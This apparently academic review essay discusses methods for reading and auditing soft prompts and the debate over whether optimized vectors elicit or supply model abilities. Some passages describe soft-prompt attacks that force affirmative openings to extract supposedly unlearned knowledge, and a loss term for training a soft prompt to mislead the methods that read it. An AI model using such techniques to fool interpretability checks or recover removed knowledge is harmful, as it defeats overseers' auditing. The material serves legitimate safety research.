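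The choice of layers is a bigger problem. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations of ℓ and ℓ*, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of them produce nonsense. They chose the best pair by comparing the outputs with the correct description, which someone with an unknown soft prompt wouldn't have. Picking the best of 1,024 attempts would also make almost any method look good. When they chose a pair using 50 synthetic tasks and applied it to others, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels, though a larger search might have done better. For now, InSPEcT is more useful as evidence that the internal states contain information about the task than as a practical way to read an unfamiliar soft prompt.

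### Looking for hidden biases

The customers of Khashabi and colleagues' imaginary résumé company already know what the soft prompt is for, so a description of its task would not help them. They need to know what its decisions are based on. Ramati and colleagues used SNLI to test whether this can be read from a soft prompt. In SNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in the dataset are more common with one of these answers, so a model can score well by relying on them.

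They trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors and saved each one after each of eight passes through the data. They then replaced the second prompt with a question about which features the task uses to assign each label. From early in training, the answers contained more of the words that earlier research had linked to particular labels. Other common words and randomly chosen words became slightly rarer.

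The researchers then checked whether the soft prompts relied on those words. For each word, they took the examples containing it and subtracted the true share of the associated label from the share the model predicted. If 65 percent of the examples containing "outside" are labelled entailment and the model predicts entailment for 70 percent, the bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when InSPEcT's output had mentioned biased words, and centred on zero when it had not. A sign test gave a probability of about 3 in 100 billion that a difference this large would arise by chance.

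This is the best evidence that InSPEcT can reveal something its user didn't already know. But the probability makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because successive copies of one soft prompt are not independent observations. Training may also increase both the biased words and the biased predictions without one indicating the other. A stricter test would compare soft prompts at the same stage of training to see whether those whose descriptions mention a word rely on it more.

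In a second case, the descriptions were partly right but still misleading. SST-5 has five labels, but InSPEcT often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With the soft prompts behind these descriptions, the model did confuse neighbouring labels, classifying 43 percent of the "terrible" reviews as terrible and 50 percent as bad. But it also classified 55 percent of the "great" reviews correctly, so it was using a label that the descriptions left out.

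Ramati and colleagues also tried a few accurate descriptions as prompts in place of the soft prompts. Accuracy fell from 0.90 with the soft prompt to 0.75 with the description on SST-2, and from 0.96 to 0.62 on Subj. On AG News it fell from 0.95 to 0.084, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing, probably because the model often didn't answer with one of the labels. The AG News description was a list of topics, four of them correct, so a person could identify the task from it even though it didn't get the model to do the task.

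### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoid the search over layers by training a model to describe soft prompts. They start with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model they made the soft prompts for, and adjust it with a small set of added weights. The input is a soft prompt of 20 vectors, and the target output is a description of its task. Training requires a large collection of tasks, each with its own data, soft prompt and description.

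The researchers built two such collections and trained a translator on each. The first has 5,500 synthetic classification tasks. Each task has five related labels, such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula, with 100 generated sentences per label, and its description is the list of labels. The second comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of varied language tasks. It has 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing, and each task's description is its written instruction. Because 539 tasks is a small number, they added ten paraphrases of every instruction.

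On synthetic tasks held out of training, the first translator recovered 80 percent of the labels. It also did well on the five datasets from the InSPEcT experiments. It listed all five SST-5 labels and five of the six TREC labels, though with extra words such as "wonderful" and "awful". The translator found labels in soft prompts that InSPEcT could hardly read, which supports the idea that better tools can read what projection misses.

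To test whether the second translator's texts were more than plausible, the researchers used them as prompts and scored the outputs from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answers. The translations averaged 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' average of about 0.70, while InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 percent. About 84 percent of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt that gave no information about the task, compared with 47 percent for InSPEcT. The translations also worked with GPT-4o mini, a model from another company, so they act as ordinary instructions rather than strings that happen to affect one model.

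The 32 percent figure understates how well the translator works. On the training tasks, the original written instructions scored about 0.24, so even a perfect description in that style would recover only about a third of what the soft prompt achieves. The remaining gap must come from things the instructions leave out, such as the exact form of the answers. But the researchers tried ten translations for each task on training examples and kept the best one, while a single translation averaged only 0.18. This selection favours texts that help with the task, whether or not they describe the soft prompt accurately.

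Some translations were completely wrong but fluent, so a reader could not spot the error from the style. The second translator, for example, described the SST-5 prompt as sorting sentences into invitations, calls to share a tweet and other information. Other translations mixed correct and invented content. The Subj translation named both labels but described the texts as Amazon food reviews with details such as price and weight, although Subj consists of sentences about films. The translator appears to have got the labels from the vectors and filled in the rest from its training.

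Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the translator to identify the task, not to explain how the model solves it. They suggest building future training tasks from smaller known steps, so that a translator could learn to list the steps. The present limitation could be serious in the résumé example. If the training data describe every ranking prompt as ranking by merit, a translator will learn to describe a biased prompt that way too. Training would reward this because the target text comes from the official description, not from a study of the prompt's behaviour.

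### Neighbours that match the behaviour

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that nearest neighbours can be informative. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained single input vectors to replace instructions such as "Answer in French." They trained each vector to make a frozen model produce the same response probabilities as it did when given the written instruction. The vectors covered 15 behaviours, including five languages and several response lengths. On Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, they worked about as well as the written instructions, with 92.0 percent compliance against 91.7.

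On both Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the token nearest to each language vector was the language's name, with a cosine similarity between 0.44 and 0.52, far above the about 0.09 that chance might produce. The vectors for response lengths were closest to digit tokens that matched their limits, such as "50" and "70", so reading either kind of vector by projection would have given the right answer.

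The starting values may explain this. Radevski and colleagues started each vector at the average of the token embeddings in its instruction, and they say this is why the vectors stay near related words. A rough calculation supports their explanation. If an instruction has n tokens whose embeddings are equally long and mutually perpendicular, their average has a cosine of 1/√n with each. That is 0.50 for four tokens and 0.45 for five, and "Answer in French." has about four. The measured cosines are therefore close to those the starting vector would have had before training.

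This doesn't explain why the language name came first rather than "Answer" or "in". The name's embedding may be longer, which would give it more weight in the average, or training may have moved the vector toward it. Listing the nearest tokens before and after training, or starting the French vector from unrelated words, would help to decide between these explanations.

Radevski and colleagues also trained a vector to join two behaviours, so that the model answers in French and in fewer than 50 words, for example. This vector started at zero rather than from the embeddings of any words. On pairs that included a behaviour left out of the vector's training, Qwen3-8B followed both instructions 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when the embedding of the ordinary word "and" replaced the vector and 62.1 percent when nothing did. The vector is therefore useful, but its nearest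 tokens have cosines of only about 0.09 to 0.10 and no evident meaning. Starting without words may not be the only reason, because the training also pushed the vector away from the directions of the behaviour vectors.

The wayward prompts of Khashabi and colleagues started at an irrelevant text and ended near it. The language vectors of Radevski and colleagues started at a correct instruction and probably ended near it for much the same reason. A reader who doesn't know where the training started can't tell the two cases apart.

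Initialization can't explain the second experiment. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses ten labelled images to train soft prompts for detecting objects in specialized pictures, such as aerial photographs, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. The prompts have one to three vectors, placed between the image and the text, and each vector starts at the embedding of a single space character. After training, the nearest text tokens are still close to the starting ones, so projection onto the vocabulary shows very little.

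Such a model also turns small patches of an image into input vectors of the same size as its token embeddings, so these can serve as neighbours too. When the researchers left the object's name out of the text, the patches nearest to the soft prompt showed that object. When they included the name, the nearest patches no longer did. The paper suggests that the vectors then act as general instructions for detection, but this is a guess based on the neighbours. The contrast makes sense, though, because the soft prompt has to identify the object only when the text doesn't.

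So a vector may look meaningless only because the vocabulary is the wrong thing to compare it with. This is good evidence that projection is the problem, but it comes from examples, and a vector close to an image patch may not act like one. The soft prompts also improved a newer model in the same series without retraining. The gain was only 0.8 points on a 100-point detection score, compared with more than 3 for the original model, so much of what the vectors encode may still be specific to one model.

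### Separating a faithful reading from a plausible one

In the same vision-language experiments, the researchers asked the model, with the soft prompt in place, to describe the objects it was detecting in each training image, and then had it condense the answers into one instruction. When used without the soft prompt, this instruction matched the best dedicated search for a written prompt, which scored 12.5. The object names alone scored 10.8. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure without the soft prompt. A capable model may be able to write a useful instruction from the training images alone, so only the difference in score between the two instructions can be credited to the soft prompt. The other methods would benefit from the same control.

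Another safeguard is to hide something in the soft prompt that the describing model couldn't guess. Hu and colleagues do this with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mention it. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats, had it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers, and trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on those continuations. They did the same for dogs, eagles and owls. Because they wrote the original prompt, they know what a faithful reading should contain, and a model would have no reason to guess cats from a list of numbers.

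The SALVE method puts the soft prompt in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. Because the model often answers with a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant, or repeats the request, SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 64 possible next sentences and adds each to the text so far. It then measures the model's loss on 256 training examples with each resulting text as the system prompt, and keeps the four texts with the lowest loss.

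SALVE's texts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and one described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that search for text without verbalizing a soft prompt never named the animal. One of these, OPRO, uses another language model to propose prompts from examples of the data, and it produced a description of a strict solver of number puzzles. A sceptic would expect that kind of plausible description, but the soft prompt made it possible to identify the animal.

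This success has limits. SALVE chooses its sentences by how well they fit the training data, so the final text depends on the data as well as on the vectors. The recovered texts also differed from the original prompts and had a higher average loss (0.437, against 0.410 for the originals and 0.523 for no prompt). The hidden content started out as a written instruction, which should make it easier to put back into words than a skill that nobody has described.

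The results also show that performance is a poor test of meaning, because two prompts can do almost equally well on the data used to select them and still differ greatly in content and in their other effects on the model. On the number sequences, prompts found by GBDA, a gradient-based search over tokens, had an average loss of 0.452, while those from LARGO, an earlier method that verbalizes soft prompts, had an average loss of 0.449. But GBDA's prompts were gibberish that never named the animal, and the model given them chose it as its favourite only 9 percent of the time. LARGO's prompts named the animal in 7 of 20 runs, and the model chose it 38 percent of the time.

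A test of faithfulness should therefore use inputs unlike those that produced the soft prompt and its description. Testers should use the description to make a specific prediction about how the model will respond to these inputs, then check it by running the model with the soft prompt. For example, if a soft prompt ranks résumés by merit, changing only an applicant's name should not change the ranking. Repeating the description procedure with a soft prompt for another task, or with none, would show how much of the description comes from the describing model. Ramati and colleagues also suggest, but did not try, changing the description, converting it back into vectors and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

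None of these experiments used vectors built to mislead. Ramati and colleagues used soft prompts trained in the ordinary way, as did Kongsomjit and colleagues. Hu and colleagues hid a trait in the data but did not try to make the soft prompt itself deceptive. An obvious first test would be to run the methods on wayward prompts. InSPEcT has a good chance of working on them because it reads states inside the model, where the task may be clearer than at the input.

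It would be harder to deal with someone who trains a soft prompt against the reading method itself. Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty for distance from a chosen text T. The same approach would work with

ℓ(P) − γ log Pr(T | P),

where ℓ(P) is the task loss, γ is a weight and Pr(T | P) is the probability that the method describes P as T. For InSPEcT with fixed layers, for the translator and for simply asking the model, this probability changes smoothly with P, so an optimizer can raise it. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each leave a lot of room. The translator may be easier to fool than the other two, because it has been adjusted separately and nothing forces its output to agree with what the original model does. InSPEcT and direct questions use the same weights that perform the task, so hiding the task from them might also make the model worse at it. How much worse is an open question,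 and the answer would show whether these methods are safe to use on a soft prompt from someone the reader doesn't trust.

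## The view that optimized vectors reveal what a model already contains

On the third view, most of the ability that appears with a soft prompt was already in the model, and the vectors only bring it out. This is called elicitation, as opposed to supplying the knowledge or ability through the input. If this view is right, a soft prompt may be hard to describe because it contains little information.

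The best argument for elicitation is that the optimized vectors seem too small to contain the skills a model shows when given them. Lester and colleagues' five-vector prompt for the largest T5 has 20,480 numbers, about one for every 540,000 frozen weights, yet with it the model does well on examples that weren't used to train the prompt. A list of English words with their emotional tone might just fit into 20,480 numbers, but the grammar needed to apply it to a new film review would not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, two vectors were enough to recover half of what reinforcement learning had added to a model's mathematical ability. It is much more plausible that the model already had most of that ability before reinforcement learning than that two vectors hold half of it.

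The argument is weaker when the output is short and known in advance. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 8 kilobytes, as much as several pages of plain text. Although this is tiny compared with a model, it is more than enough to hold a short answer. If someone optimizes the vector on the answer itself, we therefore can't use the vector's size to determine whether the answer came from the model or the vector. The claim that the vector elicits what the model already contains is easiest to defend when the vector has to work on new inputs, or when the optimization target leaves out the answer.

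### Counting the vectors a behaviour needs

Nordby turns the argument into a measurement in *Soft prompts for evaluation*. The method is to train soft prompts of increasing length and record how many vectors a model needs before it shows a given behaviour. For a model M, a set of examples D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T },

where L(M, D, n) is the loss with a trained soft prompt of n vectors. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is within easy reach. If no number is enough, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour whatever its input.

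Many tasks have no natural threshold, so Nordby mostly uses conditional saturation, the length at which another vector stops helping:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }.

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. The published formula swaps the two losses, which must be a mistake, because any extra vector that lowered the loss would then count as saturation.

The measurement is meant for safety testing. A tester who fails to bring out a dangerous ability with written prompts can't tell whether the model lacks it or the prompts were poor. Adjusting the weights might add the ability the tester is looking for, so Nordby prefers to change only the input.

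Nordby tried this on small models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 and 410 million parameters. These are the losses for the largest model tested on each task, with soft prompts of 0 to 64 vectors:

| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text like the model's training data | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
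| Repeat a nine-token phrase | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places further on | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a route across a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict the moves of chess games | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The first two rows are unsurprising. Pythia was trained to predict such text, so there was nothing left to elicit, and one vector was nearly enough to produce simple repetition. For chess, however, the loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91, and even then the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model has no significant chess ability, only fragments of other abilities that, with a long prompt, can help it get the format of the moves right.

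Predicting the token eight places ahead shows a weakness of conditional saturation. One vector brings most of the improvement and the next 63 add little, so the behaviour looks easy to reach. But the loss is still 7.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,200 for the right token, and Nordby suspects that the prompt mainly pushes the model toward common tokens. Early saturation can therefore mean either that an ability is easy to reach or that the model lacks it. Distinguishing the two requires checking how good the performance is when it stops improving.

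The counts also depend on how well the training works. Nordby had a single consumer graphics card and could not train most prompts to convergence. In the grid task 64 vectors did worse than 16, and on ordinary text one vector did worse than none. A high count may only reflect poor training, but a low count is good evidence that a behaviour is easy to elicit. Counts are even harder to compare across models, because a vector has 512 numbers in the smallest model and 1,024 in the largest. For chess and the grid, Nordby trained a small extra network to compute each vector from conditions such as the players' ratings, so the number of vectors understates the number of trained parameters.

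Nordby claims that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts, which use the same kind of gradients. This claim is too strong, because successful training by gradient descent does not guarantee that every ability has an input that brings it out, or that an optimizer will find that input. If a model does a task only after one particular long password, the loss may be almost flat around every other input and give the optimizer no direction to follow.

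The remaining task is closer to a test of elicitation, because the model was known to have had the ability before. Nordby compared the chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with the pretrained model it came from. The chat version's loss on web text was 0.0245 higher. A 64-vector prompt for each model cut that difference by nearly two thirds, to 0.0087. Both differences are tiny, and the prompted chat model still switched to dialogue more often than the pretrained one. But the chat model had evidently kept most of its earlier way of predicting text.

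### Questions for a model trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private or dangerous material. It allows a stricter version of the same test. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) checked whether the knowledge was gone from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 write 55 short-answer questions about the books.

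They placed one or more vectors v after a question and repeatedly updated them to make a chosen opening more likely:

v ← v − 0.001 · sign(slope of the loss).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number in v moves up or down by the same 0.001. The chosen openings expressed agreement to answer the question but did not contain the answer. The loss therefore could not push the vectors toward "Sirius Black", the name of Harry's godfather, and if the model went on to produce that name, it had to come from somewhere other than the loss. This makes the experiment better evidence for elicitation than one that optimizes for the answer.

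The researchers ran 100 steps and had the model answer after each one. The scoring was generous, since a question counted as solved if any of these answers contained the right keyword. In some runs they also decoded text from the model's earlier layers, which multiplied the number of attempts.

| Model and method | Attempts per question | Questions solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 34.5 |
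| Unlearned model | 1 | 3.6 |
| Unlearned model, best attack, last layer only | 100 | 25.5 |
| Unlearned model, best attack, all layers | 100 from each layer | 30.9 |
| Unlearned model, random sampling without an attack | 100 | 27.8 |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | many | 38.2 |

Much of the knowledge was therefore still there, but it could be found without an optimized vector. Sampling 100 ordinary answers at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random, worked better than the attack on the last layer and almost as well as the attack on all layers. With 55 questions, the gap between 30.9 and 27.8 percent is about two questions. The combined score is higher than the original model's, but the original model had only one attempt at each question and would presumably also have done better with more.

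The vectors did make each attempt more likely to succeed. When the attack triggered the chosen opening, 9.7 percent of the answers were right, compared with 3.6 percent for sampling. But most answers were still wrong, and a tester would need the answer key to pick out the right ones. The method would therefore be close to useless for finding out what information a model contains about a subject the tester doesn't know. When asked to name the three-headed dog, for example, the attacked model produced several emoji before "Fluffy". Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether forcing an affirmative response leads to more fabricated content.

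Other details fit elicitation well. When all the questions shared a single prompt and only the last layer was decoded, the success rate was 25.5 percent with one vector or five, but 16.4 percent with twenty. Separate prompts for each question did worse than a shared one. If the vectors had been supplying the answers, adding vectors and training a prompt for each question should have helped. When all layers were decoded, a single vector trained on a quarter of the questions also solved 28.6 percent of the others. Some of the recovered names, such as Aragog for a giant spider, are nearly impossible to guess.

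The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that would not appear in a model's other training data. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on these facts, then used two unlearning methods to make it forget 1 percent of them. They always optimized the attack to make the model produce "Sure, the answer is". They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Answers to ordinary questions scored 0.28 and 0.26 after the two unlearning methods, and attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. Prompts trained on a quarter of the questions raised scores on the rest to as much as 0.52.

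These figures are harder to interpret than the Harry Potter ones. The score combines many responses to each question, and the paper reports no repeated sampling on TOFU for comparison. (The paper describes the combined score as the minimum over the responses, though the maximum would match how it counts success elsewhere.) An answer can also share words with the correct one without containing the fact, for instance by restating the question. Some of the rise may therefore come from having more attempts, or from answers that resemble the correct one only in wording.

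### What a prefix can and cannot change

The theoretical support for elicitation comes from Petrov and colleagues' analysis of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions. When the model processes position i, it gives every position j a share of attention aᵢⱼ. To compute these shares, it scores how well position i matches each position j, takes the exponential of each score, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the shares add up to 1. Each position contributes a vector vⱼ, and the output is the weighted sum tᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

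Now put a vector s in front of the text. It adds a term to the total but leaves the scores between the words of the text as they were. If the new vector takes the share αᵢ, the other shares and the output become

a′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) aᵢⱼ
t′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ + αᵢ Ws,

where W is a fixed matrix of the layer. Suppose a position gives three words the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half of the attention. The shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. No prefix can reverse that order in this layer, although retraining the weights can. All a prefix can do is weaken the old output and add a push in the fixed direction Ws. With n prefix vectors the push can be any of the weighted mixtures of n such directions, but the mixture hardly varied between inputs when the researchers measured it.

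They tested the consequences on very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had a single layer and had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0 percent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that. A second model was trained equally often on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which one was wanted. A one-vector prefix could select any of these tasks, with accuracies between 90 and 98 percent. The prefix seems to select among solutions that the model computes side by side.

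Prefixes could also combine skills the model already had. With a 12-vector prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, with 93 percent accuracy. On a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, the prefix reached only 1 percent. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the failure. In a smaller model, LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, reached 92 percent on the counting task with exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix that failed.

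If large models behave like these small ones, a soft prompt that works is evidence that the model already had the skill, or at least its parts. Petrov and colleagues add that a failed prefix suggests the model lacks the skill. That inference is riskier, for the same reasons that Nordby's high counts are ambiguous.

The result covers prefixes that act at every layer, but a soft prompt enters only at the first. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that any limit on such prefixes also limits soft prompts in models where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. In these models, the states at the prompt's positions never depend on the text that follows, so a soft prompt has the same effect as a prefix made of those states. The proof fails for encoders in which every position attends to every other, such as the encoder in T5, the model Lester and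 colleagues used.

The position of the vectors also matters. Petrov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for soft prompts placed after the text, because the vectors' states in deeper layers then depend on that text. Schwinn and colleagues placed their vectors after the question, so the best-known theory of elicitation does not directly cover one of the main experiments in its favour.

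Even for prefixes, the restriction on attention is exact only within one layer. The shift that a prefix causes in one layer changes the states that the next layer receives, and so can change what the next layer attends to. In an analysis that leaves out the other parts of the network, Petrov and colleagues show that the next layer's attention scores contain new terms that depend on one position or the other, while the term that depends on both positions is only scaled. Retraining can change that term as well. With many layers and the nonlinear steps between them, it is much less clear what prefixes cannot do, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

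*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes what it calls the popular view that prefixes cannot alter attention. In its experiments, prefixes changed language models' attention patterns considerably, and more so as the prefix grew longer relative to the text. Much of this disagreement is about what "attention pattern" means. A long prefix takes a large share of attention away from the text, which changes the overall distribution. But the paper's formula has the same structure as the one above and leaves the ratios of attention within the text unchanged.

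### What the universality results take back

An example in Petrov and colleagues' first paper is a problem for the argument that a model with frozen weights must already contain whatever an optimized vector makes it produce. They construct a transformer that can output any text of N tokens when given a single input vector whose coordinates list those tokens. With a vocabulary of ten, the vector (0.2, 0, 0.3) makes the model output tokens 3, 1 and 4, in that order. All the content comes from the vector, even though the weights never change. The researchers set this example aside as unlike real models, which learn from tokens and not from vectors that serve as lookup tables.

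Four months later they took the idea much further. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, to any precision, if one chooses the right prefix. For a function with one number as its output, the core of the construction is the sum

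f(x) ≈ Σ exp(λ x·pₖ) qₖ.

Each prefix position supplies a point pₖ on the sphere and a value qₖ. An input x close to pₖ has a large dot product with pₖ, so qₖ gets a large weight in the sum. A larger λ makes each point's influence more local, and adding points captures finer detail. The prefix works as a table of example values, and attention interpolates between them. For functions of whole sequences, the proof needs a transformer whose depth grows linearly with sequence length.

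This result contradicts the general claim that a prefix can only bring out skills the model already has. The attention formula still holds, because the construction does not need to change how the model attends to the text. Petrov (2025) combines the two papers this way in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both, and concludes that a prompt can in principle be as expressive as retraining the whole model.

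The theorem shows only that some fixed weights exist for which the right prefix can do anything. The 2024 paper states that its "pretrained" weights are constructed rather than trained, and the theorem does not show that Llama 2 has such weights. The prefixes may also have to be extremely long. In the lowest dimension the theorem covers, the prefix length that the proof guarantees is sufficient grows as the 378th power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that length by a number with 114 digits. This is an upper bound, and much shorter prefixes may be enough for many functions.

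Other work also proves both universality and limits. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves universality even for transformers with one layer and one attention head, but also shows that memorizing an arbitrary dataset with one layer can require exponentially many soft-prompt vectors. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proves that a sufficiently powerful transformer can approximate any function in a broad class with the right prompt. It also constructs, for a given single layer, datasets that no prompt of any length can make the layer memorize. These results are compatible because the universality proofs let the mathematician choose the weights, while the limits apply to weights that are already fixed, as they are when someone trains a soft prompt.

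*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to expect elicitation in trained models. It treats a model trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task and updates it using the prompt as evidence. If three tasks were equally common in training, a good prompt can raise the probability of one of them from a third to almost 1, but no prompt can raise a probability that starts at zero. The paper concludes that some tasks cannot be achieved with any prompt and require changes to the weights. This account fits hard prompts better than soft ones. If a vector produces states that no text produces, the model has not learned to weigh it as evidence and may not respond as a Bayesian predictor would.

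### A control with a model that lacks the knowledge

Theory allows both possibilities, so each claim of elicitation needs experimental support. The experiment needs to show that a soft prompt succeeds on the model being studied and that the same procedure fails on a model that lacks the knowledge.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses trained prefixes to test whether GPT-2 contains particular linguistic information, and repeats the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. With the real GPT-2, the prefixes did as well as or better than the standard method, which trains a separate classifier on the model's states. They did barely better than always giving the most common answer when the weights were random. This is good evidence that the information came from GPT-2. But even on the random model the prefixes scored well above chance, apparently because they had learned which answer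 was most common. A prefix can evidently supply simple facts about the data by itself, so a fair test has to subtract what those facts add to the score.

A random network is a weak control, however, because it can't process language at all. If a soft prompt fails on it, that shows only that the procedure needs a trained model. The control has to share the general abilities of the model under test and lack only the knowledge in question, as in Petrov and colleagues' counting task, where the model could handle digits but had never learned to count them. For unlearning, the control would be a model that never saw the forgotten facts, attacked with the same targets and the same number of attempts. Schwinn and colleagues report no such comparison, so the rise on TOFU from below 0.3 to about 0.5 can't yet count as a measure of how much the model remembered.

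## Whether the content comes from the vector or from the model

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the comparison that earlier attacks on unlearned models had lacked. They used the TOFU dataset, whose facts are about invented writers, so a model that never trained on it can't know them. They prepared nine versions each of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). One version had never trained on TOFU, one had, and the other seven had trained on it and then gone through different unlearning methods meant to remove a tenth of the facts.

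The researchers placed vectors after a question and optimized them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model give the known answer. When this failed, they doubled the number of vectors and tried again. These are the average numbers of vectors they needed:

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

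The attack succeeded on the models in the first row with about as many vectors as it needed on the other models. It should have failed on them if the vectors only brought out what a model remembers. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

Chen and colleagues compared every pair of versions and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the versions are equally easy to attack, because the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. The lowest p-value was 0.509, for a difference of 0.45 vectors between two versions of Llama 2. That value implies a sample of roughly 47 per version, too few for a difference of less than about 1.3 vectors to be significant. But the case against the audit doesn't depend on this test, because if an attack can extract an answer from a model that can't have learned it, extracting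 the answer from another model doesn't show that the second model learned it.

The researchers also attacked the Llama 2 model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter, but that experiment has no such control, because the comparison model, Llama 3, was almost certainly trained on text about Harry Potter. They also found that, in the chat format, the unlearned model output all the supposedly forgotten information when they reworded the questions by hand. If the rewording didn't give the answers away, this is better evidence that the unlearning had failed than any result with vectors.

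### Counting the bits

To show how far the attack could go, Chen and colleagues used it to produce random strings. They drew each character from the 94 printable ASCII characters and gave the model only the vectors, with no question. A single vector was enough to produce each of five strings of 150 characters, and ten vectors produced strings of more than 400. In their list of contributions they call these "random tokens", but the experiment used characters, and 150 random tokens would contain more than twice as much information.

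A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Specifying one character from a set of 94 equally likely ones takes log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits, so a string of 150 takes about 983 bits.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Random string of 150 characters | 983 |
| One token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 | 15 |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each | 65,536 |

If a model always picks its most probable next token, each input leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, single-token prompts can then produce at most 32,000 different texts. There are about 10²⁹⁶ strings of this kind, so the chance that a randomly drawn one is among those texts is practically zero. Prompts would need at least 66 tokens, or 58 with Llama 3's larger vocabulary, for there to be as many prompts as strings, and some strings might still have no prompt that produces them.

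A vector can hold more than sixty times the information in the string. The string can't have come from the weights, because the researchers drew it at random and never trained the model on it. The model is fixed and only the vector changes from one string to the next, so the vector must carry the information that identifies the string, while the model turns the vector into characters.

The 65,536 bits are an upper limit, and a model can use only part of them because many different vectors lead to the same output. Ten vectors for 400 characters comes to only about 260 bits per vector. But Chen and colleagues stopped there for lack of computing time, and other researchers have got far more out of a single vector.

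### How much text fits in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the longest text that one optimized vector could hold. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, they reached 1,568 tokens, or roughly 1,200 English words.

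A model that predicts English well needs less help with an English text than with nonsense. To measure how much the vector contributes, Kuratov and colleagues define its information gain as

C = H(text) − H(text | vector),

where H is the sum of −log₂ Pr(token) over all the tokens of the text, each predicted from those before it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 without the vector and 1/2 with it, that token's cost falls from 3 bits to 1, and the vector has contributed 2 bits.

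They measured this for three kinds of text. The novels came from a public collection that models have probably trained on. The fan fiction was published after October 2024, too late for any of the models to have seen it, and the third kind was a list of random words. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Text | Longest stored (tokens) | Average information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,568 | 4,866 |
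| Fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The stored novels were twice as long as the lists of random words, but the information gain differed by only about 7 percent. So one vector gives this model somewhat under 5,000 bits, and how much text it can store depends on how predictable the text is. When a text was too long to store, the vector still reduced the number of bits the model needed to encode it by about the same amount.

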